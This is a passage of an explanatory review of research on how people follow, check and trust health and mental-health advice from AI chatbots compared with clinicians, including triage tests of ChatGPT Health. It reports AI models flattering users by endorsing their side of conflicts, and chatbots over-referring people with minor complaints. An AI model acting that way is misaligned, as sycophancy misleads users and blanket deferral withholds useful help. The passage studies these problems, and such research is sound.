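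The first row also makes the chatbot look better than it should, because advice can be harmless without being right. The screening checked for departures from good professional practice that could hurt someone. It didn't check whether the chatbot had correctly worked out why a person was tired, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that the trial didn't test the accuracy of technical advice. A tired person with an undiagnosed thyroid problem might follow sensible sleep advice from the chatbot and still need a blood test.

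The last column also needs careful reading, because people who don't follow sound advice haven't necessarily misjudged it. They may have forgotten it, had no time for it or found something that suited them better.

Luettgau and colleagues report no evidence of algorithm aversion, but their trial couldn't have detected it because nobody received advice from a human. If 85% of people would have followed the same suggestions from a nurse, the trial's 75.6% would be a sign of aversion. The result does show that most people are willing to act on some of the advice even when it is labelled "AI" and comes with a warning to be cautious. Everyone saw the warning, so we can't tell whether more people would have followed the advice without it.

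### Whether following the advice helped

The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms and mood into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed a hobby, a slight difference. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, which could easily be chance. In every group, about 6–8% of people got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety, and there was no sign that personal advice made this more likely.

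People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who said they hadn't. The difference was, if anything, larger among people who had talked about hobbies. This suggests that people who were ready to make a change, or who were having a good fortnight, were more likely both to act and to feel better.

The advice may still have been useful despite these results. Two or three weeks is a short time for advice about weight or a career to show benefits, and some good advice makes people feel worse at first. Someone who stops smoking on a chatbot's suggestion may be irritable and sleeping badly at the follow-up, even though quitting was an excellent decision.

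### How often people follow their doctors

Patients don't always follow doctors' advice either. *Variations in Patients' Adherence to Medical Recommendations* (DiMatteo, 2004) pooled 569 studies and found that patients failed to follow their doctors' recommendations about 25% of the time on average. The World Health Organization's *Adherence to Long-Term Therapies* (2003) put adherence to treatment for chronic illness in developed countries at about 50%.

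The first figure implies that about 75% of patients follow their doctors' recommendations, almost the same as the rate in the chatbot trial, but the match is probably a coincidence. Researchers studying doctors' advice often measure whether a patient has kept taking a drug for months, despite its cost and side effects, and some count pills or check pharmacy records. Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether they had followed advice from one conversation, and many could have done so by taking a few walks. A fair comparison would require giving people the same recommendation from either a doctor or a chatbot, then using the same method to measure whether they followed it.

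### How often people check what a chatbot tells them

High adherence is less risky if people check the advice first. For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked 297 people from several countries where they had looked for health information online in the past year. They also asked whether people had followed the information or checked it against another source.

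| Source | Users | Followed the advice | Checked the information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health websites | 203 | 65.0% | 31.0% |
| Search engines | 291 | 63.2% | 49.5% |
| Social media | 119 | 50.0% | 36.4% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 48.4% | 19.4% |

Yun and Bickmore describe people as more cautious with chatbots than with search engines. Caution would explain why people followed chatbots' information at a lower rate, but not why they also checked it at a lower rate. Both rates could be lower simply because people probably used search engines far more often than chatbots for health in the year before the May 2024 survey, and so had more occasions to follow or check what they found. The chatbot figures also come from only 63 people, 12 of whom had checked the information.

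In KFF's June 2026 poll, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, compared with 51% of people who used it less often or not at all. The experiments with unlabelled answers and skin lesions suggest that much of this confidence is misplaced.

Seeing a doctor afterwards is a stronger check, and young adults seem to do it less. In KFF's earlier poll, 36% of adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health in the past year, and 21% of that age group had asked and not followed up with a doctor. So about 58% of young users didn't follow up, compared with 42% of users of all ages. Some won't have had to, because people rarely need an appointment for a question about protein or sore muscles.

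Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days because of what AI told them. The survey question, given in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, asked about a provider "you otherwise would have seen". This measures influence better than asking whether people followed the advice, because respondents had to compare what they did with what they would have done without it. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, so many of those who skipped a visit must have acted on advice they did not strongly trust.

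The survey didn't establish how many of those visits were necessary. A chatbot might correctly tell someone that their cold will pass and save them a trip, or say the same about pneumonia and put their life at risk. Both people would answer yes to the question. In the same survey, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe, but that figure excludes people who didn't notice that their advice was unsafe.

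In a Canadian survey reported in CP24's *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* (2026), people who followed AI health advice were five times as likely as others to report a bad effect on their health as a result. But people who didn't follow the advice had little opportunity to be harmed by it, so we would expect a large ratio even if harm was rare. A more useful comparison would be with people who followed advice from a doctor, a website or a friend about similar problems.

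## Therapists, doctors and chatbots as advisers on mental health

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew the right answers, such as which skin lesions were melanomas and which headache was an emergency, so they could count how often people followed wrong advice. Questions about mental health often have no known right answer. For example, a woman who has slept badly since a row with her sister might ask whether she should cut off contact. A therapist and a chatbot might advise her differently, and experts might still disagree a year later about who was right.

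In mental health care, feeling understood is also part of the help. In TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental*, Ryan Raimi, a researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas, says some people go to a human professional "just to be heard", with no particular solution in mind. Empathy ratings are therefore more informative here than they were for advice about a mole.

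Some people never ask for help because they fear being judged. TechTarget reports that only 52.1% of US adults with a mental illness received treatment in 2024. Cost and staff shortages must be part of the reason, and stigma probably is too.

### Whether a chatbot seems less judgmental

Kosyluk et al. (2024) suggest that chatbots could reach people who have avoided treatment because of stigma. Raimi, Sezgin Ayabakan of Temple University and their colleagues expected the same when they began their research, published in *MIS Quarterly* in 2025. They ran four experiments and then interviewed 41 people.

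Temple University's *Study questions whether chatbots are more judgmental than their human counterparts* (2025) describes experiments, each with between 290 and 1,105 participants, in which people watched a conversation between an agent and a patient. The researchers told some participants that the agent was a human professional and others that it was an AI, and kept everything else the same.

In all four experiments, people found the chatbot more judgmental than the human. The researchers also report that this made people less willing to use the service, disclose information to it and follow its recommendations. The researchers assigned the label at random, so it clearly changed how people saw the agent. It is less certain that seeing the chatbot as judgmental made people less willing to use it, because a general dislike of chatbots could have made every rating less favorable.

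In the experiments, the same words seemed more judgmental from a chatbot than from a person. This finding is narrower than TechTarget's claim that participants "overwhelmingly" saw the chatbot as judgmental, because a chatbot can score worse than a therapist and still not seem very judgmental.

The interviews help explain the result. People said that chatbots lack human experience and so can't understand someone deeply or validate their feelings. They seem to have used "judgmental" to mean reaching a verdict too quickly, without understanding the person. Ayabakan adds that people judge a human professional by what that professional does and a chatbot by what it can't do.

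That isn't quite the fear that keeps people away from care. The woman might doubt that a chatbot understands her family and still find it easier to tell it something shameful, because she won't meet it at a wedding. The participants also watched someone else's conversation and said what they would be willing to disclose, without disclosing anything themselves. I think the common view could still be right about secrets, even though these experiments count against it. In a better test, researchers would ask people about something they usually hide, vary the label and count what they reveal. The researchers would also have to check that the answers were true, since Schick (2022) warns that a chatbot's human-like style may bias answers in a mental health assessment.

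In one experiment, Longoni and colleagues offered people a stress assessment. When a human was to carry it out, 40% enrolled, compared with 26% when a computer was. People were actually turning down the service rather than just rating it lower, but the experiment predates today's chatbots, so the gap may have changed.

Raimi proposes that chatbots stop claiming to know how users feel. They could instead admit that they haven't had the experience and pass on what has helped other people. This fits what the interviewees said, though he presents it as an early idea. The change might also remove language that helps, because people respond well to a chatbot's warm words when they don't know a chatbot wrote them.

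### Therapists' and AI replies compared without labels

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer strangers. They paired a therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. In late 2024, 150 US adults each rated both answers to three questions. The researchers didn't tell them that an AI had written some of the answers.

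People rated the answers from each of the three AI models higher on all five scales: clarity, relevance to the question, supportiveness, respectfulness and overall liking. A separate group of 23 licensed therapists also tended to prefer the AI answers and rated them as more professionally acceptable, though the evidence from such a small group is weaker.

The AI answers were longer and more positive, and the therapists wrote more often in the first person. The therapists' answers scored as easier to read on a readability formula, yet participants found the AI answers clearer. The AI answers also contained more hedges, such as "possibly" and "it depends", which participants evidently didn't mind. But Wang and colleagues counted hedging words without adjusting for length, so the AI answers may have contained more of them partly because they were longer.

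The researchers then asked participants whom they would rather consult about a mental health question. About three-quarters preferred a human therapist (the paper gives both 74% and 76%), 16% had no preference, and 9% leaned towards a chatbot, none strongly. The therapists were warier, with only about a quarter willing to recommend a chatbot even for general information. 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice a therapy session provides.

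These results are fairly easy to reconcile, because participants rated a single written answer to somebody else's question, while a person choosing a therapist is choosing someone who will ask questions, remember the answers and take responsibility for what happens. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, therapists probably don't do their best work on a public forum. The question about preference also left out price and waiting times. More than 40% of participants said they would be likely to use a chatbot for such questions, and people may well find a chatbot more appealing if they would have to wait six weeks for a therapist.

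Having had therapy may make people less impressed by AI answers. Participants who had been in therapy tended to rate ChatGPT less favourably against the therapists than those who had never had therapy did, although the difference was reliable only for people with less than a year of therapy. Wang and colleagues highlight an opposite result among people with more than ten years of therapy, who were especially keen on Llama. That group was only about nine people, or 6% of the sample, so I wouldn't read much into it.

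Participants correctly identified the source of both answers to a question, human or AI, 45% to 60% of the time. Someone who assumed there was one of each and guessed which was which would be right half the time, so by that standard people could barely tell them apart. Wang and colleagues instead compare the result with 16%, the rate for someone who picks points on the five-point response scale at random.

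A larger comparison, *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch et al., 2025), had a similar outcome. It used replies from therapists and ChatGPT to 18 descriptions of couples in therapy. According to Scimex's *Could your next psych appointment be with Dr ChatGPT?*, more than 800 people took part. Fortune's *In a showdown of psychotherapists vs ChatGPT the latter wins* (2025) reports that participants recognised the therapists' replies 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2%. They mostly preferred ChatGPT's replies, particularly for understanding the speaker, showing empathy and being sensitive to culture.

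*Mind Companion* (2026) describes a blind test in which eleven mental health professionals compared human therapists' original replies with replies from GPT-5.2, a much newer model. The professionals, all but one of them licensed therapists or psychiatrists, rated GPT-5.2's replies higher on every measure. Clinicians should be harder to win over by style than laypeople, so the result suggests that style alone may not explain laypeople's preference. The test used only ten pairs of replies, and the professionals judged how the text read, without knowing how a client would have got on afterwards.

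None of these comparisons can show whether people can tell good mental health advice from bad. Wang and colleagues even checked every answer beforehand to make sure it contained nothing harmful. We know that people like the AI's replies, but we still need to ask whether they like them for good reasons.

### Comfort and agreement

A reply can comfort someone without agreeing with them. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a supportive reply can do, which it calls soothing, reframing and endorsing. If the woman writes that her sister has never respected her, a soothing reply says it makes sense to feel hurt. A reframing reply suggests another explanation, perhaps that the sister was embarrassed. An endorsing reply agrees that the sister doesn't respect her, although the chatbot has heard only one side.

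The researchers took about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice and had GPT-5.6 answer each one three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models scored the replies. The table shows how far each role shifted the scores from those of the replies written without special instructions, in standard deviations.

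| Role given to the AI | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Licensed therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The AI was more comforting when told to act as either a friend or a therapist. But as a friend it agreed more with the user's version of events, while as a therapist it agreed less and more often offered another view. This gap in agreement was larger when people were venting than when they wanted advice. The shifts are modest, but they came from a two-sentence instruction, and a user can give a chatbot a similar one without thinking about it.

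The woman might not notice an endorsement. Chi and colleagues showed 94 US adults replies of all three kinds and asked them what each reply did. About three people rated each reply. By majority view, the participants spotted 18 of the 30 endorsements (60%) that two clinically trained raters had both identified, and correctly saw no endorsement in 86% of the cases where both experts had found none. If 30 replies in 100 contained a particular kind of endorsement, participants with this accuracy would catch 18 of them, miss 12 and wrongly flag about 10 other replies.

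One person reading alone would probably do worse, since individual raters hardly agreed with one another about endorsement. The experts didn't agree very well either (a kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), so this is hard for anyone to judge.

Despite this difference, people found the replies about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the friend's replies 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78, close enough for the researchers to treat them as equivalent. A company that chose between the two by users' ratings would have no reason to prefer the one that agreed less.

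Endorsement is sometimes appropriate, since the sister may really have behaved badly and someone who has been mistreated can benefit from hearing it. Chi and colleagues measured only what the replies contained, so their study can't show whether endorsement changes what people think or do.

### What agreement does to judgement and trust

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models approved of what a user had done. One set of posts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts where the vote had gone against the poster. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

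Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or didn't. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or a less approving chatbot. The table compares people who got the approving version with those who didn't.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
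| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also trusted the approving AI more, rated its replies as better and were keener to use it again.

For the imagined conflicts, the forum's votes provide a rough standard for who was at fault. By that standard the approving reply was wrong, yet people moved towards it and trusted it more. This is over-reliance, though a trust rating would have made it look like success. The result for real conflicts is harder to interpret because nobody outside the conversation knew who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more sure of themselves. Everyone also received either approving or critical advice, so the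 figures can't show how much of the gap came from approval making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologise.

Neither warm wording nor the source label reliably changed these judgements. People who thought a human had written the reply were about as easily swayed as those who thought an AI had. In the *MIS Quarterly* experiments, by contrast, the label changed how people saw the agent and how willing they said they were to follow it. A label may have more effect on whether someone opens the chatbot than on how much the advice sways them once they have read it.

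People also seem to expect nearly the opposite of how chatbots behave. They think a chatbot will be more judgmental than a person, but Cheng and colleagues found that AI models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The *MIS Quarterly* experiments used the same words under both labels, so they didn't test the effect of this difference. People who expect a chatbot to judge them harshly may be won over quickly when it responds with sympathy.

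An AI's reputation for neutrality could worsen the effects of its flattery. Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its approval, since praise from a neutral party sounds more like a factual judgment than praise from a friend, which is partly loyalty. Luettgau and colleagues found no reliable link between overall sycophancy and following advice, but they didn't vary sycophancy at random.

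### When an AI gives a second opinion on the doctor

The woman may end up with two advisers who disagree. In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI's comments on a doctor's advice affect trust in the doctor. In an online session about stress, 135 US participants met "Dr. Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour. Dr. Alex then offered to consult an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

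Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* explains that Dr. Alex was also a language model because it wasn't practical to have human doctors give every participant the same session. The experiment therefore tested one AI contradicting another, although more than half of the participants found Dr. Alex human-like.

When CareBot disagreed with the doctor, participants saw the medical question as more uncertain and trusted the doctor less. When it agreed, they found the recommendation more credible. According to Penn State's account, disagreement also made the doctor seem lazier, but according to the paper's abstract, agreement did. I'd go with the abstract, because a doctor who asks a machine and gets the same answer might well seem to have wanted someone else to do the work.

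According to Penn State, these effects appeared only when participants saw Dr. Alex as human-like. This could mean people hold a human doctor to a standard they don't apply to software. But the researchers didn't control how human the doctor seemed to each participant, and those who saw Dr. Alex as human-like may have differed in other ways, such as paying closer attention. With 135 participants, comparisons between these groups are also imprecise.

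Some loss of confidence after a disagreement is reasonable. The table shows how likely the doctor is to be right after the AI gives its opinion on a yes-or-no question. The figures are for a doctor who is right 80% of the time on that question, assuming that the doctor's errors and the AI's are unrelated.

| How often the AI is right | Doctor is right, if the AI agrees | Doctor is right, if the AI disagrees |
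| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 86% | 73% |
| 80% | 94% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 31% |

A patient should ignore the opinion of an AI that is no better than a coin toss, but if the AI is as accurate as the doctor and the two disagree, each is equally likely to be right. CareBot's disagreement increased uncertainty most among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans, and a larger increase makes sense given that belief.

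The question of whether CBT suits someone doesn't fit this table well, though. Several kinds of therapy might help the same person, so two advisers can recommend different ones without either being wrong. Participants didn't learn during the experiment whether CBT was the better choice, so we can't say whether those who lost trust in Dr. Alex were mistaken.

To handle such disagreements, the researcher S. Shyam Sundar recommends that doctors explain why the AI might differ, for instance because its data came mostly from white, Western patients and this patient isn't one. Chen suggests the gentler approach of saying that a tool has highlighted a few points worth exploring. Sundar's approach gives patients a reason they can weigh. Chen's might preserve trust, but patients who don't realise that the AI disagreed can't take that into account.

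### Whom people follow when the two disagree

Trust ratings don't show whose advice people follow when their advisers disagree. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher asked 1,606 US adults to choose, though about lung cancer screening rather than mental health. Participants imagined that a scan had found a small nodule and chose between another scan in six months and a more thorough test immediately. The researchers report the percentage who followed the radiologist's recommendation. Where the radiologist recommended waiting, subtracting that figure from 100% gives the share who chose the immediate test, since there were only two options.

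| What the advisers recommended | Chose the immediate test |
| --- | --- |
| Radiologist alone: wait | 37.0% |
| Radiologist and AI: wait | 36.7% |
| Radiologist: wait. AI: test now | 52.1% |
| Radiologist: test now. AI: wait | 64.5% |

The share of participants who chose the test was about 15 points higher when only the AI recommended it than when both advisers said to wait, and about 28 points higher when only the radiologist did. Both warnings gave the same finding and the same estimate of risk, so the AI's had a little over half the effect of the radiologist's. Participants were still far from ignoring the AI, and just over half followed its warning against the radiologist's advice.

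Madanay and colleagues conclude that radiologists lose patients' confidence when they recommend less testing than the AI, but not when they recommend more. Participants who generally prefer to have everything possible done were especially unhappy with a radiologist who wanted to wait. Participants may have been siding with whichever adviser was more cautious. The experiment had no condition in which both advisers recommended the test, so it can't show how much an AI's reassurance would weaken a doctor's warning.

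People seem less willing to side with the AI when the next step is treatment. In *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, only one focus group participant would trust the AI's diagnosis and go ahead with the treatment. Participants particularly valued the doctor's independent assessment when the doctor doubted the AI. A test mostly means lost time and some worry, while treatment can do harm if the diagnosis is wrong.

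Most people would apparently prefer the doctor to decide without any AI. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 US adults which arrangement they would trust most for a complex diagnosis. Of these, 62.8% chose the doctor's expertise alone, 26.7% chose a doctor who decides first and then checks with an AI, and 7.8% chose an AI whose diagnosis a doctor then reviews. The sample was a convenience panel, about two-thirds male and fairly well off, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country. But the preference for a doctor who decides first matches what Schaffernak and colleagues found with imagined visits to an eye doctor.

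In the experiment by Madanay and colleagues, participants chose after reading the AI's warning, and many found the warning hard to dismiss. It is easier to say that the doctor alone deserves the most trust before anyone has disagreed with the doctor.

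## When an AI tells people to see a professional

Chatbots are an alternative to doctors and therapists as a source of advice, but they also tell people to see one. Users have to decide how much weight to give that recommendation, as with any other advice. The weight should depend partly on how often the chatbot recommends a doctor to people who don't need one.

A chatbot could bring up professionals with the headache sufferer from the earlier example in several ways:

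- A standing disclaimer, such as "I'm an AI, not a doctor, and this isn't medical advice", describes the adviser and gives him nothing to do.
- Blanket deferral means telling nearly everyone to consult a professional, whatever the case. "If you're concerned, please speak to a healthcare provider" would suit a brain bleed and a hangover equally well.
- A confident referral is a firm instruction to seek a named kind of care within a stated time, and the chatbot gives it only when the case calls for it. An example is "Go to an emergency department now, because a severe headache that starts suddenly can mean bleeding around the brain."

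### How much a referral tells the user

Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms to an AI, and 100 of them need urgent care. A cautious AI refers 98% of those who need it and 90% of everyone else. A selective AI refers 90% of those who need it and 15% of everyone else.

| | Cautious AI | Selective AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referred, and need urgent care | 98 | 90 |
| Referred, but don't need it | 810 | 135 |
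| Chance that a referred person needs urgent care | 11% | 40% |
| Urgent cases missed | 2 | 10 |
| Chance that a person not referred needs urgent care | 2.2% | 1.3% |

Before asking, each person had a 10% chance of needing urgent care. A referral from the cautious AI raises that to 11%, so it adds almost no information. A referral from the selective AI raises it to 40%, which is a good reason to seek care. The selective AI is also more reassuring when it doesn't refer someone. It misses more urgent cases, but its 10 misses are among 775 people it didn't refer, whereas the cautious AI didn't refer only 92 people.

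Those misses are serious. The selective AI overlooks eight additional urgent cases per 1,000 people, but it spares 675 people an unnecessary referral, or about 84 for each additional miss. If everyone followed the advice, the cautious AI would be better for anyone who thinks one missed case is worse than 84 unnecessary trips. That view is much easier to defend for a brain bleed than for an infected toe.

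But people don't always follow a referral. If they act on 60% of the cautious AI's referrals, about 59 of the 100 urgent cases reach care. The selective AI matches this if people act on about 65% of its referrals. They may well do so if they know it seldom refers anyone. But someone who has asked a chatbot about three symptoms in a year can't easily tell which kind of AI they are using.

### The decline of the disclaimer

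*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) put 500 common patient questions, three times each, to AI models released between 2022 and 2025. It counted explicit statements that the model wasn't a medical professional or couldn't give medical advice. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from 2022 and 0.97% from 2025.

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the mix of companies changes from year to year, so how steeply the rate fell is uncertain. It is clearer that the rate did fall, since among OpenAI's models it went from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

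For questions about medical images, the researchers report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Their results for individual models suggest a smaller drop, to an average of about 10% in 2025. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still attached a disclaimer to 69% of its answers about chest X-rays.

Disclaimers also seem to have depended more on the subject than on the danger involved. Across all the years, they appeared in 12.6% of answers about mental health, 4.8% about emergencies and 2.5% about medicines and their interactions.

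The researchers didn't count phrases such as "I suggest you consult your physician" as disclaimers. A model could therefore have dropped every disclaimer and still have told everyone to see a doctor, so the audit doesn't show whether this blanket advice has become less common.

Sharma and colleagues want developers to put a disclaimer on every medical answer, because users may mistake fluent text for advice that a clinician has approved. They also want the wording to reflect how serious the case is, which I find more promising. If every answer carries the same disclaimer or hedge, it can't help users tell good answers from bad ones. A disclaimer that is more urgent in more serious cases does give users information, though at its most urgent it is close to a referral.

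Models that were more accurate on medical images used fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), which also worries the researchers. This isn't bad in itself, because a well-calibrated adviser would be less cautious if it were more accurate. Newer models may also have improved and dropped their disclaimers at the same time, without either change causing the other.

The audit measured whether disclaimers were present but didn't test whether they change readers' behavior. The UK trial of personal advice can't show that either, because every participant saw its warning to be cautious.

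### A test of ChatGPT Health's referrals

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within four days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had collected 960 of its responses for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. The researchers presented each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variations, changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether someone close to the patient had offered an opinion. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care. Three physicians had decided the correct answers beforehand, accepting one level in half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels in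 the other half.

The table covers the vignettes with only one right answer.

| What the patient needed | Responses | Right level chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rest and monitoring at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| A doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| A doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| An emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

In 33 of the 64 emergency responses (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead. That rate comes from only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery), ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. The miss rate across both sets is 17%, but it would change with a different choice of emergencies,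 so neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate for real patients.

The asthma answers show how the errors arose. In one response, the system noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then played this down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the system recognises classic emergencies but does badly when the danger depends on how the illness is likely to progress.

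The results for harmless conditions reveal more about selectivity. ChatGPT Health told 65% of these patients to see a doctor, usually at a scheduled appointment. The figure was 95% when the vignette contained only symptoms and history, all that most people at home can supply. So even if it also referred every patient who needed a doctor, "see a doctor" would be about as uninformative as the cautious AI's referral in the example. "Go to the emergency department" was far more informative, since ChatGPT Health never said it to patients who could safely stay at home.

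The opinions of friends and family affected responses to the borderline vignettes, where physicians accepted two answers. Some patients reported false reassurance, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and others reported a false alarm. With an added opinion, 13.3% of responses shifted to a different level of care, compared with 3.3% without one. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, a slim majority that the paper's abstract emphasises. Of the 32 shifts that followed an opinion, 30 stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable. In vignettes with one right answer, opinions had no reliable effect. The man with the headache might have typed that his sister thought it was only a migraine. This test suggests that her opinion would have mattered mainly if his case was already borderline.

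### When the crisis banner appeared

ChatGPT Health can also show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The researchers wrote seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again with two versions of each scenario and 16 variations of each version. The banner appeared for 4 of the 14 versions, but in none of the 160 responses to the other 10.

In one scenario, a 27-year-old patient had thought about a specific method of suicide. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only the patient's thoughts and history, but in none of 16 when it also included normal blood tests, which have no bearing on suicide risk. Across the scenarios, the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who hadn't thought of a method than for patients who had.

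Even when the banner was missing, the written answer could still refer the patient to a doctor. For the 27-year-old, it always recommended seeing one within 24–48 hours, which the physicians accepted. But a crisis line can help someone right away, and a patient who sees no banner may conclude that the situation isn't that serious. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people can't learn when to rely on a safeguard that appears unpredictably.

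The study tests what ChatGPT Health wrote, but no patient read the responses, so it doesn't show what people would have done. A patient might ignore a correct referral, or might go to hospital when struggling for breath whatever ChatGPT Health recommended.

### Whether the test was fair

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in practice. In a fuller reply in Medical Economics, the company said people are meant to use the product over several turns of conversation, adding context and answering follow-up questions, while in the study ChatGPT had to give one recommendation from one message. OpenAI also pointed out that only a limited number of users had access at that stage.

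Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested a version of this objection. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave 17 scenarios to five leading models. Overall accuracy was 63.6% in a format like the original study's and 70.1% when the models answered patient-style messages in their own words.

In one asthma case, two models recommended emergency care far less often when the question was multiple choice. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. A free-text answer can recommend seeing a doctor tomorrow and going to a hospital if the breathing gets worse, but no single multiple-choice option included both.

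The paper's title claims more than this, though. Two Claude models got the asthma case right every time in both formats. When the researchers ran the original study's exact prompts for asthma and ketoacidosis on two of the models, the pattern reversed. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in 7 of 16 asthma attempts and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis attempts. Removing the exam-style instructions from those prompts helped some models and hurt others. So the format can create apparent errors, but it doesn't explain all of them, and many real errors remain because accuracy was 70% even in the more favorable format.

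Fraile Navarro and colleagues also used single messages, so OpenAI's main point about conversation remains untested here. Conversation could help if the chatbot asks good questions. But Ramaswamy and colleagues call their own test conservative, because real users leave out symptoms that the vignettes spelled out. The Oxford triage trial supports this, at least for models that didn't ask enough questions.

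An AI's stated confidence is little help to a user who wants to know which referrals to trust. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots chose between four levels of urgency and rated their confidence. Of the 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots underestimated. Stated confidence helps users judge a referral only when the adviser expresses it selectively.

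### How developers score referrals

OpenAI has been changing how its models handle health questions. It says its GPT-5 models are more likely to ask follow-up questions and to hedge, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, asking for relevant context and explaining uncertainty. The company opened the health feature to more US users in July (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026), so the January test no longer covers the current product.

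OpenAI judges such changes with a benchmark called HealthBench. It scores answers against criteria written by clinicians, which cover safety, clarity, attention to the individual's situation and "appropriate escalation of care", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health*. More than 260 physicians in 60 countries advised on the product. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that the company's physician advisers also write realistic health scenarios and test the models on them.

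A rubric can specify things that a simple accuracy score can't, such as whether an answer gives a reason for going to hospital. But what counts as appropriate escalation depends heavily on which cases are in the test. The table scores the two imaginary AIs from the start of this section on three mixes of cases, with one point for each correct decision about whether to refer someone.

| Cases in the test | Cautious AI | Selective AI |
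| --- | --- | --- |
| All urgent | 98% | 90% |
| Half urgent | 54% | 87.5% |
| One in ten urgent | 19% | 85.5% |

A developer who tested only emergencies would choose the cautious AI and could unintentionally train later models to send everyone to a professional. The original ChatGPT Health study shows why a test should include minor complaints too. It found that the system sent most people with minor complaints to a doctor, which a test of emergencies alone would have missed.

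### Whether people act on referrals

Firm advice to see a professional could change many decisions. *The potential of virtual triage AI to improve early detection* analysed 12,000 sessions with an automated symptom checker and found that 33.5% of people who reported symptoms of any of five life-threatening conditions hadn't been planning to seek medical care. Some of them may have clicked through the question about their plans without thinking, and many people with such symptoms turn out to have something milder, but a good referral could still matter for a large group.

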